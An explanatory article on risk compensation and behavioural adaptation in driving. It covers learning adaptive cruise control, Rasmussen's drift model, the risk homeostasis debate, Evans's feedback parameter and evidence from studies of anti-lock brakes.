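# Risk compensation and co-adaptation between human operators and adaptive automation

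## What is risk compensation, and how does it change when the automation learns?

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a protective measure by behaving less cautiously, which cancels part or all of the safety it added. The usual example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how large the effect is, mostly for equipment that does not change after it leaves the factory. Some newer automation updates its behaviour from data on the people who use it, so person and machine can each adapt to the other.

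Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap behind the vehicle in front, is a simple example. Suppose a driver finds the factory gap too long, because other cars keep cutting into it, and presses the accelerator to shorten it. That press is an override, an act by which a person takes control from the automation or corrects it. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller, tested on five people in a simulator, that also learns from the override. After an accelerator press, it stores a shorter preferred gap for that speed, within fixed limits, and keeps to it afterwards. A press on the brake lengthens the gap. Over the following months, the driver might get used to following closely in a car that brakes in good time, look away from the road a little longer, and one day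 shorten the gap a bit more. The controller would store that change too. By the end of the year, both the driver and the controller would behave differently, and they would be keeping a gap that nobody had decided on.

The timescale of months is supposition, since each simulator drive lasted 300 seconds. Cruise control that learns from the driver is already on sale. Kia's *Based on driving style*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a cruise control that continuously learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed. It learns only while the driver is driving, which seems to mean with the cruise control off. Hyundai says that its similar system regularly updates itself to the driver's latest style, and that its engineers programmed it to avoid learning unsafe patterns.

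### Margin and the ways of losing it

The driver in this example is the operator, the person who runs or supervises a system, even with both feet off the pedals. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) explains that even in cars that steer and control speed at the same time, the driver must watch the road throughout and is fully responsible. The driver and the cruise control form a joint system, which is judged by what they do together.

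Margin is the distance between the current operating state and the safety boundary, the set of states beyond which the operator loses control or an accident becomes likely or unavoidable. For a car following another, margin can be measured in metres or seconds. The boundary can move even when the car's behaviour doesn't change. For example, a two-second gap leaves less margin on a wet road than on a dry one.

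Behavioural adaptation is the broadest term. The OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990) defines it as behaviour that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or the user, and that the people who made the change did not intend. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) use this definition in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, for which they interviewed sixty Australian drivers. The behaviour need not be harmful. One driver they interviewed keeps farther back from the car ahead to avoid setting off the collision alarm, although a designer might well have hoped for that effect.

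Risk compensation is the kind of behavioural adaptation that offsets a safety gain. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes an early version from 1938, in which the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks argued that a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Suppose a driver needs 40 metres to stop and keeps 60 metres of clear road ahead, a margin of 20 metres. New brakes that stop the car in 30 metres raise the margin to 30. If the driver then lets the clear road shrink to 55 metres, the margin is 25 metres and half the gain remains. A driver who holds the ratio of clear road to stopping distance constant, as Gibson and Crooks supposed, keeps only 45 metres clear, a margin of 15 metres, which is less than the original 20. The term "risk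 compensation" therefore does not specify how much safety people give back. Risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust until risk returns to a level they accept, predicts that they give back all of the gain.

Complacency and skill decay can also reduce the safety margin without anyone choosing to take more risk. Complacency means monitoring the automation less than its true failure rate warrants, so rarely checking a device that almost never fails can be sensible. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

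The interviews that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios collected contain an example of each. One driver with a rear-view camera parks much closer to objects than before. This is compensation, because the driver is still looking and uses the camera's help to leave less clearance. Another driver, using adaptive cruise control, approached a red light, wondered why the car was not slowing, and had to brake quickly. The system stops the car only when a vehicle in front stops, and there was none. This driver had stopped checking rather than chosen a smaller margin, which is complacency. A third interviewee said his wife could no longer reverse-park as she used to when she got a loan car without a reversing camera. These self-reports illustrate the terms but don't show how common each problem is.

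Compensation, complacency and skill loss differ in how they respond when someone switches the automation off and tells the operator. A driver who had been compensating can go back to the old gap at once, and a complacent driver can start watching again, but a driver who has lost a skill needs practice to regain it. This test for telling the three apart is a bit rough, because habits outlast the equipment. One interviewee, when driving cars without a blind-spot indicator, still took the missing signal to mean that the next lane was empty. The three can also feed one another, and Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios present them as parts of one process in which growing trust leads to over-reliance. A short gap also looks the same on a data recorder whichever of the three produced it.

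### Two meanings of adaptive automation

The phrase "adaptive automation" has an older meaning that has little to do with learning. After the Second World War, engineers divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. Hancock and colleagues, in *Human automation interaction research* (2013), describe adaptive automation as the alternative, in which the system assigns functions to person or machine in real time to manage workload. An autopilot might take over altitude-keeping while the pilot handles a busy approach, then give it back when the workload drops. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classified these systems by what they change and what triggers the change. The older meaning is still in use. *DEV* (2025), a framework for driving automation, raises or lowers the level of automation according to the risk arising from driver, vehicle and surroundings.

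In this older sense, the tasks move, but the rule that moves them can stay as the designer wrote it. In the newer sense, the controller itself changes. For instance, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, use one driver's accelerator presses during overtaking as training data, aiming to produce the acceleration that would have made the press unnecessary. Control engineers have long used the related term "adaptive control" for a controller that adjusts its own settings as the system it controls changes. The similar terms caused enough confusion that Sheridan (2011) set out to clarify the difference in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*.

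Here, "learning controller" means the newer kind of adaptive automation, whose behaviour changes with data gathered while it is in use. A system can be adaptive in both senses, for example by learning when to hand a task back. The distinction matters because a fixed rule stays the same while the operator gets to know it. Two cars of the same model with the same fixed rule respond alike to the same situation, but with learning controllers they may respond differently after six months with different owners. A safety test from before the sale would then describe a controller that has since changed.

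### Rasmussen's picture of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a well-known account of how a working system loses its safety margin without anyone deciding that it should. He starts from the premise that instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people always have some freedom in how they do it. We can picture each possible way of working as a point on a flat surface, with three boundaries around the usable area. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the company can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not keep up. The third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, is the safety boundary, beyond which people lose control of the process and accidents happen.

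Ways of working shift constantly within this area. People adapt their methods as circumstances change from day to day, and Rasmussen compared these small local changes to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures give the changes a direction. Management pushes for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways of doing the job, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Variations that save money or effort tend to stick, and the others tend to die out. Nobody is aiming at an accident, but both pressures push work toward the one remaining side, where no equally steady pressure pushes back. This gradual drift in the normal way of working is called migration.

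The drift toward the safety boundary can go unnoticed for a long time, because people feel cost and effort every day but rarely notice the boundary. In a plant with several independent defences, a worker can breach one and see no effect. How close that worker is to an accident depends on which other defences colleagues elsewhere have let lapse. Rasmussen used the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 as an example. People responsible for loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each been saving time or money within their own department, and none of them could see the whole. No one knows exactly where the true boundary lies, either. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a Surfing Complexity blog essay on the model, points out that this is why the diagram has a second line inside the true one, marking the boundary as people perceive it. The space between the two lines is the margin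 for error. Safety campaigns can push work back from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

In this model, a protective device widens the margin between normal operation and the safety boundary. Rasmussen expected that people would very likely adapt and use the extra room. The effect on safety then depends on how easily they can recover near the boundary. If the device also makes loss of control more abrupt, people who have moved back toward the boundary may be worse off than they were without it.

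Rasmussen's diagram is hard to test. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) observes that it specifies no variables to record, no units of movement and no measurable boundaries. Almost any accident will therefore fit it afterwards. Car-following is easier to test because a gap in seconds is easy to record, although the boundary's location still has to be estimated. Rasmussen also wrote chiefly about companies under competitive pressure, whereas a private motorist has no management. Being late for work may create similar pressure, but that is an assumption.

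In Rasmussen's diagram, people move toward less effort. A learning controller moves too, and its designers commonly count fewer overrides as success. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used pedal presses to measure discomfort and distrust. Because overriding takes effort, a controller that learns to make overrides unnecessary moves in the same direction as the operator. Unless someone builds in a limit, that measure of success does not account for the safety boundary.

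### The claim, link by link

An operator and a learning controller together may move toward the safety boundary faster, or end up nearer to it, than either would alone. This claim depends on four links, each of which researchers can test separately.

1. Operators spend margin when they feel protected. The test is to measure speed or gap with and without the protection, after people have had time to get used to it. If they keep the whole gain, the claim loses its starting point.
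2. Trust lowers monitoring and overrides. Trust is the operator's expectation that the automation will do the job, and reliance is what the operator actually leaves to it. As trust grows, operators should look less often and let things go further wrong before they step in; that tolerance is the override threshold. A bare count of overrides cannot show this, because the count also falls when the controller has simply got better.
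3. The controller learns from the changed behaviour. This depends on which data reach it. A system like Kia's, which learns only while the driver is driving, would pick up a habit formed under cruise control only if the driver carried it over into manual driving. A filter such as the one Hyundai describes would weaken the link to the extent that it recognises unsafe patterns.
4. The two changes reinforce each other. Each step by the controller has to prompt a further step by the operator, and the reverse. To test it, one would compare the full pair with an operator using a frozen controller, and with a learning controller facing an operator whose behaviour stays constant.

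Operators could use up safety margin, trust could grow and the controller could learn without these changes reinforcing one another. If a driver prefers a gap of 1.5 seconds and the car is set to 2, the driver might press the accelerator for a week until the controller learns 1.5, and then be content. The margin is smaller than the manufacturer intended, but it doesn't keep shrinking. Reinforcement requires the driver's preference to change, so that 1.5 seconds comes to feel roomy once the car has held it for a month without trouble. A short experiment would struggle to distinguish a driver whose preference is fixed from one whose preference is shifting. That takes observation over months, and the Department for Transport's review, which drew on 59 studies, still called for long-term research on how drivers adapt.

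## Do people hold their risk at a constant level?

Most researchers accept that drivers respond to safer cars and roads, but they disagree about how far the response goes. If people hold their risk constant, an operator will eventually use up all the safety margin a better controller adds. Some devices will leave people safer and others won't if they respond instead to other things, such as time saved or how hard the task feels. Better brakes are a convenient case for comparing the theories because a driver can feel the difference on the first day.

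### What each theory predicts for better brakes

The economist Sam Peltzman treated safety as something people trade for other things they want. In his 1975 model, as Vrolix describes it, a driver chooses an amount of "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and recklessness, and accepts a higher probability of death in return. Safety equipment reduces the risk that comes with each unit of intensity. Suppose each minute saved on a trip adds a 0.2-in-a-million chance of dying, and a driver saves ten minutes, for a total risk of 2 in a million. If new equipment halves the risk per minute saved, driving at the old speed would carry a risk of 1 in a million. But the driver might choose to save fifteen minutes and accept a risk of 1.5 in a million, which is half the reduction the equipment would have given at the old speed. The model predicts that a driver with better brakes will go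 faster, but it doesn't predict how much faster.

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that the population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. In his account, road users compare the risk they perceive with their target and drive more or less carefully to close the difference. Their actions add up to an accident rate, which after some delay changes the risk they perceive. Wilde compared this process to a thermostat in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011). The thermostat's setting determines how warm a house is in the long run, even if the boiler is replaced with a more powerful one. Similarly, better brakes might reduce accidents for a while if drivers misjudge the improvement, but the old rate should return.

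Wilde's claim concerns accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, not per kilometre. Suppose drivers average 50 km/h and crash once in 10,000 hours, or once in 500,000 km. If better brakes lead them to average 60 km/h and they still crash once in 10,000 hours, they crash once in 600,000 km. The accident rate per kilometre would fall, although an hour of driving would be as dangerous as before.

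Both men start from the idea that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, and Wilde defined the target as the level of risk at which people expect the greatest overall benefit from their travel. But if better brakes make speed less dangerous, a person weighing benefits against drawbacks would ordinarily drive somewhat faster and still be safer than before. Full compensation requires the preferred level of risk to stay the same when the risk of driving at a given speed changes, and it is hard to see why it should.

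Wilde allowed that actual risk can differ from the target for a long time if people consistently misjudge it, just as a faulty thermometer keeps a house too warm or too cold. Under strict homeostasis, an operator who perceived risk accurately would act more cautiously whenever the joint system came too close to the safety boundary, which would stop migration toward it. The danger would come from automation that hides its near misses, because the operator would then underestimate the risk.

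The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala doubted that drivers weigh risk for most of a trip. In their zero-risk model, from the 1970s, drivers normally feel no risk because experience has taught them which margins keep them safe. They sense danger only when a margin gets too small, and then they drive more cautiously. Being in a hurry or enjoying the drive has the opposite effect. With better brakes, a driver in a hurry can go faster before feeling any danger, while one who was content with the old speed has little reason to change.

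Ray Fuller, an Irish psychologist, proposed that drivers regulate how difficult driving feels. That depends on how the road's demands compare with what the driver can manage at that moment. Better brakes make driving easier, and the driver can restore the usual difficulty by speeding up or by doing something else at the same time, such as talking on the phone. Compensation could therefore reduce attention without changing speed. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans describes an earlier experiment by Fuller that fits this account in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter available online from Science Serving Society. Twelve army drivers each followed another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days, and they left longer gaps as they tired.

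The OECD's term "behavioural adaptation" doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can't be used to predict how drivers will respond to better brakes, but this neutrality has made it a useful common label. Rudin-Brown and Jamson's collection, *Behavioural Adaptation and Road Safety*, starts from the OECD definition. In it, Wilde defends homeostasis, and other contributors update risk allostasis theory, a later version of Fuller's account.

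### Evans's feedback parameter

Evans wanted to record what road users do before deciding why they do it. He related the safety change that actually occurs to the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The feedback parameter, f, stands for the users' response. Suppose engineers promise that new brakes will cut crashes by 20%.

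| f | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 × 20% | 24% fewer crashes |
| 0 | 1 × 20% | 20% fewer crashes |
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 20% | 10% fewer crashes |
| −1 | 0 × 20% | no change |
| −1.2 | −0.2 × 20% | 4% more crashes |

Strict homeostasis predicts an f of −1, at least per hour of driving, for any safety measure that doesn't change the target level of risk. Peltzman's model allows a wide range of values. Gibson and Crooks imagined a driver who lost 5 metres of margin when better brakes should have added 10, which gives an f of −1.5, measured in metres.

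Real cases fall all along this range. In an experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could restrict the drivers' acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74 when margin is measured in seconds. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but kept more grip in reserve. Evans estimated f at between −0.1 and 0.2 for laws requiring seat belt use.

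Painted crosswalks had the worst result. In a five-year American comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the marked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans suspected that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behaviour justified. But people who choose marked crossings may also differ from those who don't, which could explain some of the excess.

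Evans's equation has a weakness that affects most evidence from crash statistics. It attributes any shortfall to behaviour, including any caused by overly optimistic engineering estimates. If the brakes in the table could have prevented only 10% of crashes, f would be −0.5 even if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

### Testing the strong theory

Peltzman tested his own model on American accident data from 1947 to 1972. In the mid-1960s, regulators had begun to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other equipment. He projected the death rate from the years before regulation and found that the new rules had not lowered it, but that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. A padded dashboard has no direct effect on pedestrians, so if more of them die after cars become safer for their occupants, drivers have probably become less careful.

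Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, disputed the size of the effect. According to Vrolix, they extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as the share of driving on rural roads, the share of truck traffic and the average weight of cars. They too found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. The dispute shows that the choice of variables can change the answer, and a series of 35 years is short for so many variables, so neither study is a sound basis for an exact value of f.

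American states adopted seat-belt laws at different times, which gave researchers more data. Graham and the economist William Evans (not the Evans of the feedback parameter) used figures from 50 states for 1975 to 1987. They found that the laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. This was close to what technologists had predicted, so Graham and Evans rejected homeostasis. They also found that pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3% in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else. These increases look like compensation, but they are a little puzzling, because weaker enforcement should mean fewer newly belted drivers and so less compensation.

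Simulators allow tighter control. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, had seventy people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60, drive a simulator under two conditions. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph in one condition and 30 to 40 mph in the other. Oncoming traffic kept to the same speed in both, so drivers had less time to spare when they overtook the faster cars. If they had not changed how they drove, they should have had more collisions. But they adjusted within a ten-minute drive, hitting other vehicles significantly less often and pulling out less often when an oncoming car was in view.

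Hoyes and colleagues described this as overcompensation and as the clearest support for Wilde's theory so far. It is good evidence that people respond quickly to a danger they can see, but weaker evidence that they keep risk at a constant level, because collisions fell below the earlier level and the experiment ended before anyone could see whether they would return to it. Drivers also went faster and followed more closely in the condition meant to be riskier. That condition may not have been riskier, because faster traffic ahead gives people less reason to overtake. The researchers replied that people in the simulator keep overtaking cars travelling at up to 40 mph, and that both participants in a pilot study had judged the condition more hazardous.

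Face masks allowed a more direct test of the psychology. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) distinguished compensation, which concerns people's effect on the objective risk, from homeostasis, a mechanism in which a drop in perceived risk makes people take more risk. In more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris, masked or unmasked experimenters asked pedestrians for directions. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer to a masked experimenter. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, participants stood 12 to 18% closer to masked characters, but those who thought the mask made no difference to the risk did not stand reliably closer.

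So perceived risk seems to drive the behaviour, much as Wilde supposed, but the compensation was only partial. Aranguren and colleagues put their results into a contagion model with assumptions chosen to favour a full offset, including that a mask only halves the risk and that people stand 15 cm closer because of it. Even in this model, the mask left people safer. A driver's choice of speed is different from a pedestrian's choice of distance, but few road studies have measured perceived risk and behaviour together.

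Reviews of the road evidence reach a similar conclusion. Grayson's *Behavioural adaptation* (1996), written for the British government, drew on more than a hundred publications and found little evidence that compensation of any kind routinely reduces or cancels the effect of safety measures. Vrolix (2006) found general agreement that road users adapt to certain measures. These conclusions are compatible because drivers can adapt to some measures, such as brakes, and hardly at all to others, such as airbags.

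### Can any result count against homeostasis?

As Hoyes and colleagues describe Wilde's theory, people can restore their target risk by changing how they drive, switching to another form of transport (a motorcyclist takes the train in bad weather) or staying at home. A driving experiment covers only the first of these. If drivers with better brakes do not speed up enough to cancel the benefit, a defender of the theory can say that they compensated elsewhere, for example by making trips they would once have avoided. The defender can also appeal to time, because the theory allows the initial response to be too large, too small or exactly right. Hoyes and colleagues conceded that any result they found could have been reconciled with the theory.

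The target itself is a more serious problem. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams said that people often underestimate compensation, but he still called the theory "plausible but untestable". He argued that nobody can measure a target level of risk and that no single index covers all the losses that accidents cause. If accidents fall after a safety measure and stay down, a defender of the theory can always infer that the target fell too, and nobody can check that inference without a separate measurement of the target.

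American traffic deaths per distance travelled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002, according to Evans's *Traffic Safety* (2004). Deaths per hour of travel would have stayed constant only if average speed had risen about seventeenfold. Better medical care accounts for some of the fall, but hardly for that much. Wilde preferred to count accidents per head of population, which he said had shown no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment. Yet *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* describes dramatic reductions over forty years in Sweden and the United Kingdom, per head as well as per kilometre. Risk homeostasis can explain those reductions only if people in both countries came to accept much less risk.

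Wilde defended risk homeostasis theory by arguing that the target level of risk depends on costs and benefits that other people can observe or change. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, he presented evidence from seven nations that traffic deaths per head rise and fall with the economy. He took this as a sign that people accept more risk when they gain more from driving. He also expected rewards for safe behaviour to succeed where engineering fails. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, he cited a review of over 120 evaluations of workplace programmes, which found that incentives were generally more effective than engineering improvements.

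These predictions could have failed, so the theory is testable. But they mainly test whether motives affect accidents, and Peltzman, Summala and Fuller would all accept that they do. A recession also changes who drives and how far, and Wilde acknowledged that incentive schemes lead people to under-report minor accidents. Neither the recession finding nor the incentive finding shows that risk returns to its old level after an engineering improvement.

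Sweden's 1967 change from driving on the left to driving on the right has the same limitation. Casualties fell sharply, then returned to earlier levels over about a year. The case for the theory in Wilde, Robertson and Pless's *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* rests partly on such changeovers. Drivers were more cautious until they discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is strong evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but driving on the right is no safer in itself than driving on the left, so drivers had no lasting safety gain to cancel.

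A Finnish trial of reflector posts is better evidence for Wilde, because the posts did improve visibility. Researchers compared 548 km of randomly selected road with posts against 586 km without. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate per kilometre did not appear to fall. Compensation may well have been complete on those roads. But strict homeostasis requires complete compensation for every safety measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk, and the evidence on seat belts is enough to rule that out.

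### When to expect partial compensation

People are more likely to compensate for a change they notice. Evans knew of no case in which a safety change that road users could not see had produced a measurable response. Drivers can feel how well their brakes work, for example, but hardly any know whether their car has reinforcing beams inside its doors. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) complicates this rule. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and were told only about the eye tracker. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tasks. This is weak evidence about how people choose a speed in traffic.

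The change also has to affect the person's own task. Brakes, tyres and headlights alter what a driver can do at every bend, and the driver learns from each use, whereas an airbag has no effect until there is a crash. Rune Elvik, a road-safety researcher whose work Vrolix summarises, therefore expected people to adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make injuries less severe. He also expected more adaptation where people had already been adapting to the hazard. Drivers who slow down for a narrow road, for example, will speed up when it is widened. In New South Wales, speeds were about 3 km/h higher for every extra 30 cm of lane width.

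Finally, people must have something to gain by using up the margin. A driver who is late can use better brakes to go faster and save time, while one who is out for a quiet drive may gain nothing. This may be why averages hide large differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, based on national records in Israel, found that cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets, but after accounting for parking tickets, the association held only for cars that also had parking tickets.

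People who have a motive to compensate for a change in risk also need the freedom to do so. The injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund included control among his conditions for compensation, because people whose behaviour is tightly controlled have little room to compensate. Adaptive cruise control leaves drivers a good deal of room, because they can shorten the gap to the car ahead. A manufacturer can prevent this by setting a minimum gap, but drivers can still use up the safety margin by looking away from the road for longer.

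## What happened when cars got anti-lock brakes?

In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock. A car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead no matter how the driver steers, and a car with locked rear wheels can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second while the driver keeps pressing the pedal. ABS doesn't learn from its driver, so it shows how people use an extra margin of safety when only they can adapt.

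Anti-lock brakes (ABS) worked very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an evaluation for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the agency's tests. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS switched on, no vehicle swung out of line. With ABS switched off, the vehicle swung round in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant, a very slippery surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels push up a ridge of stones that helps to stop the car. The test drivers were experts who knew they had to brake firmly.

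One German engineer predicted that equipping every car with anti-lock brakes would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15%. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out that such forecasts assumed drivers would keep the same speeds and following distances.

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the prediction from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis that drivers would eventually cancel the whole benefit of ABS. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS, so that careful drivers could not all choose the same type of cab. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

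Accounts of the accident result differ. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports no overall difference in crash rates. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports that drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents than drivers who covered the same distance in similar conditions, but gives no figure. Pfafferott's account is probably the better guide to the direction of the difference, because the Munich study was part of a project at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, where Pfafferott worked. Most likely, the ABS cabs had a few more accidents but the excess was small enough to be chance, which would make the two accounts compatible. Neither account shows the fall in accidents that engineers expected.

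The two groups of cabs had equal numbers of crashes, but of different kinds. According to Evans, the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, which he took to mean that ABS had reduced the total harm.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the safety that ABS provides in certain conditions. *Evaluation of In-vehicle safety devices* (Färber, Färber and Popp, 1998), citing an earlier summary of the Munich work, reports that drivers with ABS drove more riskily and aggressively. Many believed that ABS shortened braking distances on every road surface, and some believed that it improved their grip on the road even when they were not braking. Drivers with such beliefs can end up less safe than they were without ABS, even if they are only trying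 to keep their risk the same. But the researchers recorded behaviour at least a year after the accident period had ended, so they could not show that these habits had caused the accidents.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a Norwegian study, covers 213 taxis driving to Oslo airport on an ordinary road. Researchers measured speed, following distance, lane changes and lane position from video, then asked the drivers about themselves and their cars when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter time gaps than taxis without them. They went no faster, possibly because dense traffic kept drivers from choosing their own speed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers or other features of the cars could account for that.

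The researchers had expected drivers to compensate more for ABS than for airbags, as Elvik's reasoning suggests, and the distances drivers kept from the car ahead supported this. But the researchers had not assigned the cars at random, so drivers who liked to follow closely may have been more likely to have ABS. Taxi drivers also have more reason than most motorists to use up the added safety margin, because they earn more by arriving sooner.

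On a dry road, where ABS helps least, a driver can cancel its benefit by following slightly closer. A car travelling at 80 km/h might need 35 metres to stop. If ABS shortened that by 5%, it would save less than 2 metres, which the car covers in under a tenth of a second. A driver who then followed a quarter of a second closer would give up about three times that distance.

Speed can have the same effect. Issues in Science and Technology describes a test-track study in which drivers chose how fast to go on wet surfaces. After practising with ABS they drove slightly faster, and their emergency stops were no shorter than with standard brakes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so driving about 8% faster, at 54 km/h instead of 50, cancels a 14% reduction in braking distance. The feedback parameter f was therefore about −1 for stopping distance. The drivers still kept one benefit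 of ABS, the ability to steer while braking.

### The American crash record

American evaluations cover far more drivers, but they have to infer behaviour from crashes. They compare crashes that ABS might affect with crashes it should hardly affect. Kahane and Dang describe an early NHTSA analysis of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. Cars from the last two model years without ABS were in 431 run-off-road crashes and 1,021 multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. For the first two model years with ABS, the numbers were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. Fatal run-off-road crashes had risen by 28% relative to the comparison group, which nearly cancelled a fall in fatal collisions with pedestrians and with other vehicles on wet roads.

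Kahane and Dang then analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007, when drivers had had longer to get used to ABS. The table gives their estimates of the change due to four-wheel ABS. Light trucks include pickups, SUVs and vans. Most of the crashes counted in the columns for all crashes were non-fatal.

| Type of crash | Fatal, cars | Fatal, light trucks | All, cars | All, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
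| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −8% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +6% | +1% | −11% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% | +8% | +42% |
| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | +1% | −17% | −20% |

Both overall reductions in the all-crash columns were statistically significant, but neither overall change in fatal crashes was. The 9% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes by cars was also significant. It came mainly from wet, snowy or icy roads, where these crashes rose 34%.

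These figures contradict the view, common around 2000, that drivers had offset the entire benefit of ABS. That conclusion, in Issues in Science and Technology, was based partly on insurance records, which showed about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both 1991 models without ABS and 1992 models with it. Kahane and Dang note that many such claims come from low-speed bumps that ABS could hardly prevent. If the German forecast of a 10 to 15% reduction had applied to all American crashes, a 6% reduction would give an f between −0.4 and −0.6. This range is only a rough indication, because the forecast was for severe crashes in another country.

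In the American data, ABS helped most in preventing collisions with other vehicles. On wet, snowy or icy roads, at-fault collisions of this kind fell by 37% for cars. Evans, who worked for General Motors, found something similar when he compared seven of the company's 1991 models, which lacked ABS, with the same models from 1992, which had it. On wet roads in five states, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front. If American drivers started to follow more closely, as the Oslo taxi drivers apparently did, this evidently offset only part of the benefit.

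Evans also found that cars with ABS were about 30% more likely to be hit from behind on wet roads, perhaps because they stopped faster than the driver behind expected. This is a problem for the NHTSA estimates of fatal crashes, because Kahane and Dang included cars struck in the rear in their comparison group of crashes that ABS should not affect. If ABS causes more of these crashes, their method makes ABS look somewhat better than it is. Evans's estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the correction could be small.

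### Why did more cars run off the road?

Compensation could explain the extra run-off-road crashes. A driver who trusts the brakes may enter a wet bend too fast, and ABS cannot prevent a skid caused by cornering speed alone. But there are several other explanations, and some would apply even if drivers had not become less cautious.

Many early owners did not know how to use the brakes. The pedal vibrates when ABS is working, and drivers could mistake this for a fault and lift their foot. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a police officer did this during a high-speed chase, in one of the first accidents involving ABS. Other drivers pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. From 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers taught drivers to press hard and keep pressing. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the early years and 9% from 1995 to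 2007. In the later period, the increase was similar for newer and older car designs, so Kahane and Dang suspected that it had shrunk because drivers understood ABS better.

Ordinary compensation should grow as drivers discover what their brakes can do, so the decline suggests that misuse caused much of the early excess. Overconfidence could still have played a part, because drivers who at first expected too much of ABS, as many did in Munich, could have become more cautious once they learned its limits. The public campaigns also warned drivers not to follow more closely or corner faster.

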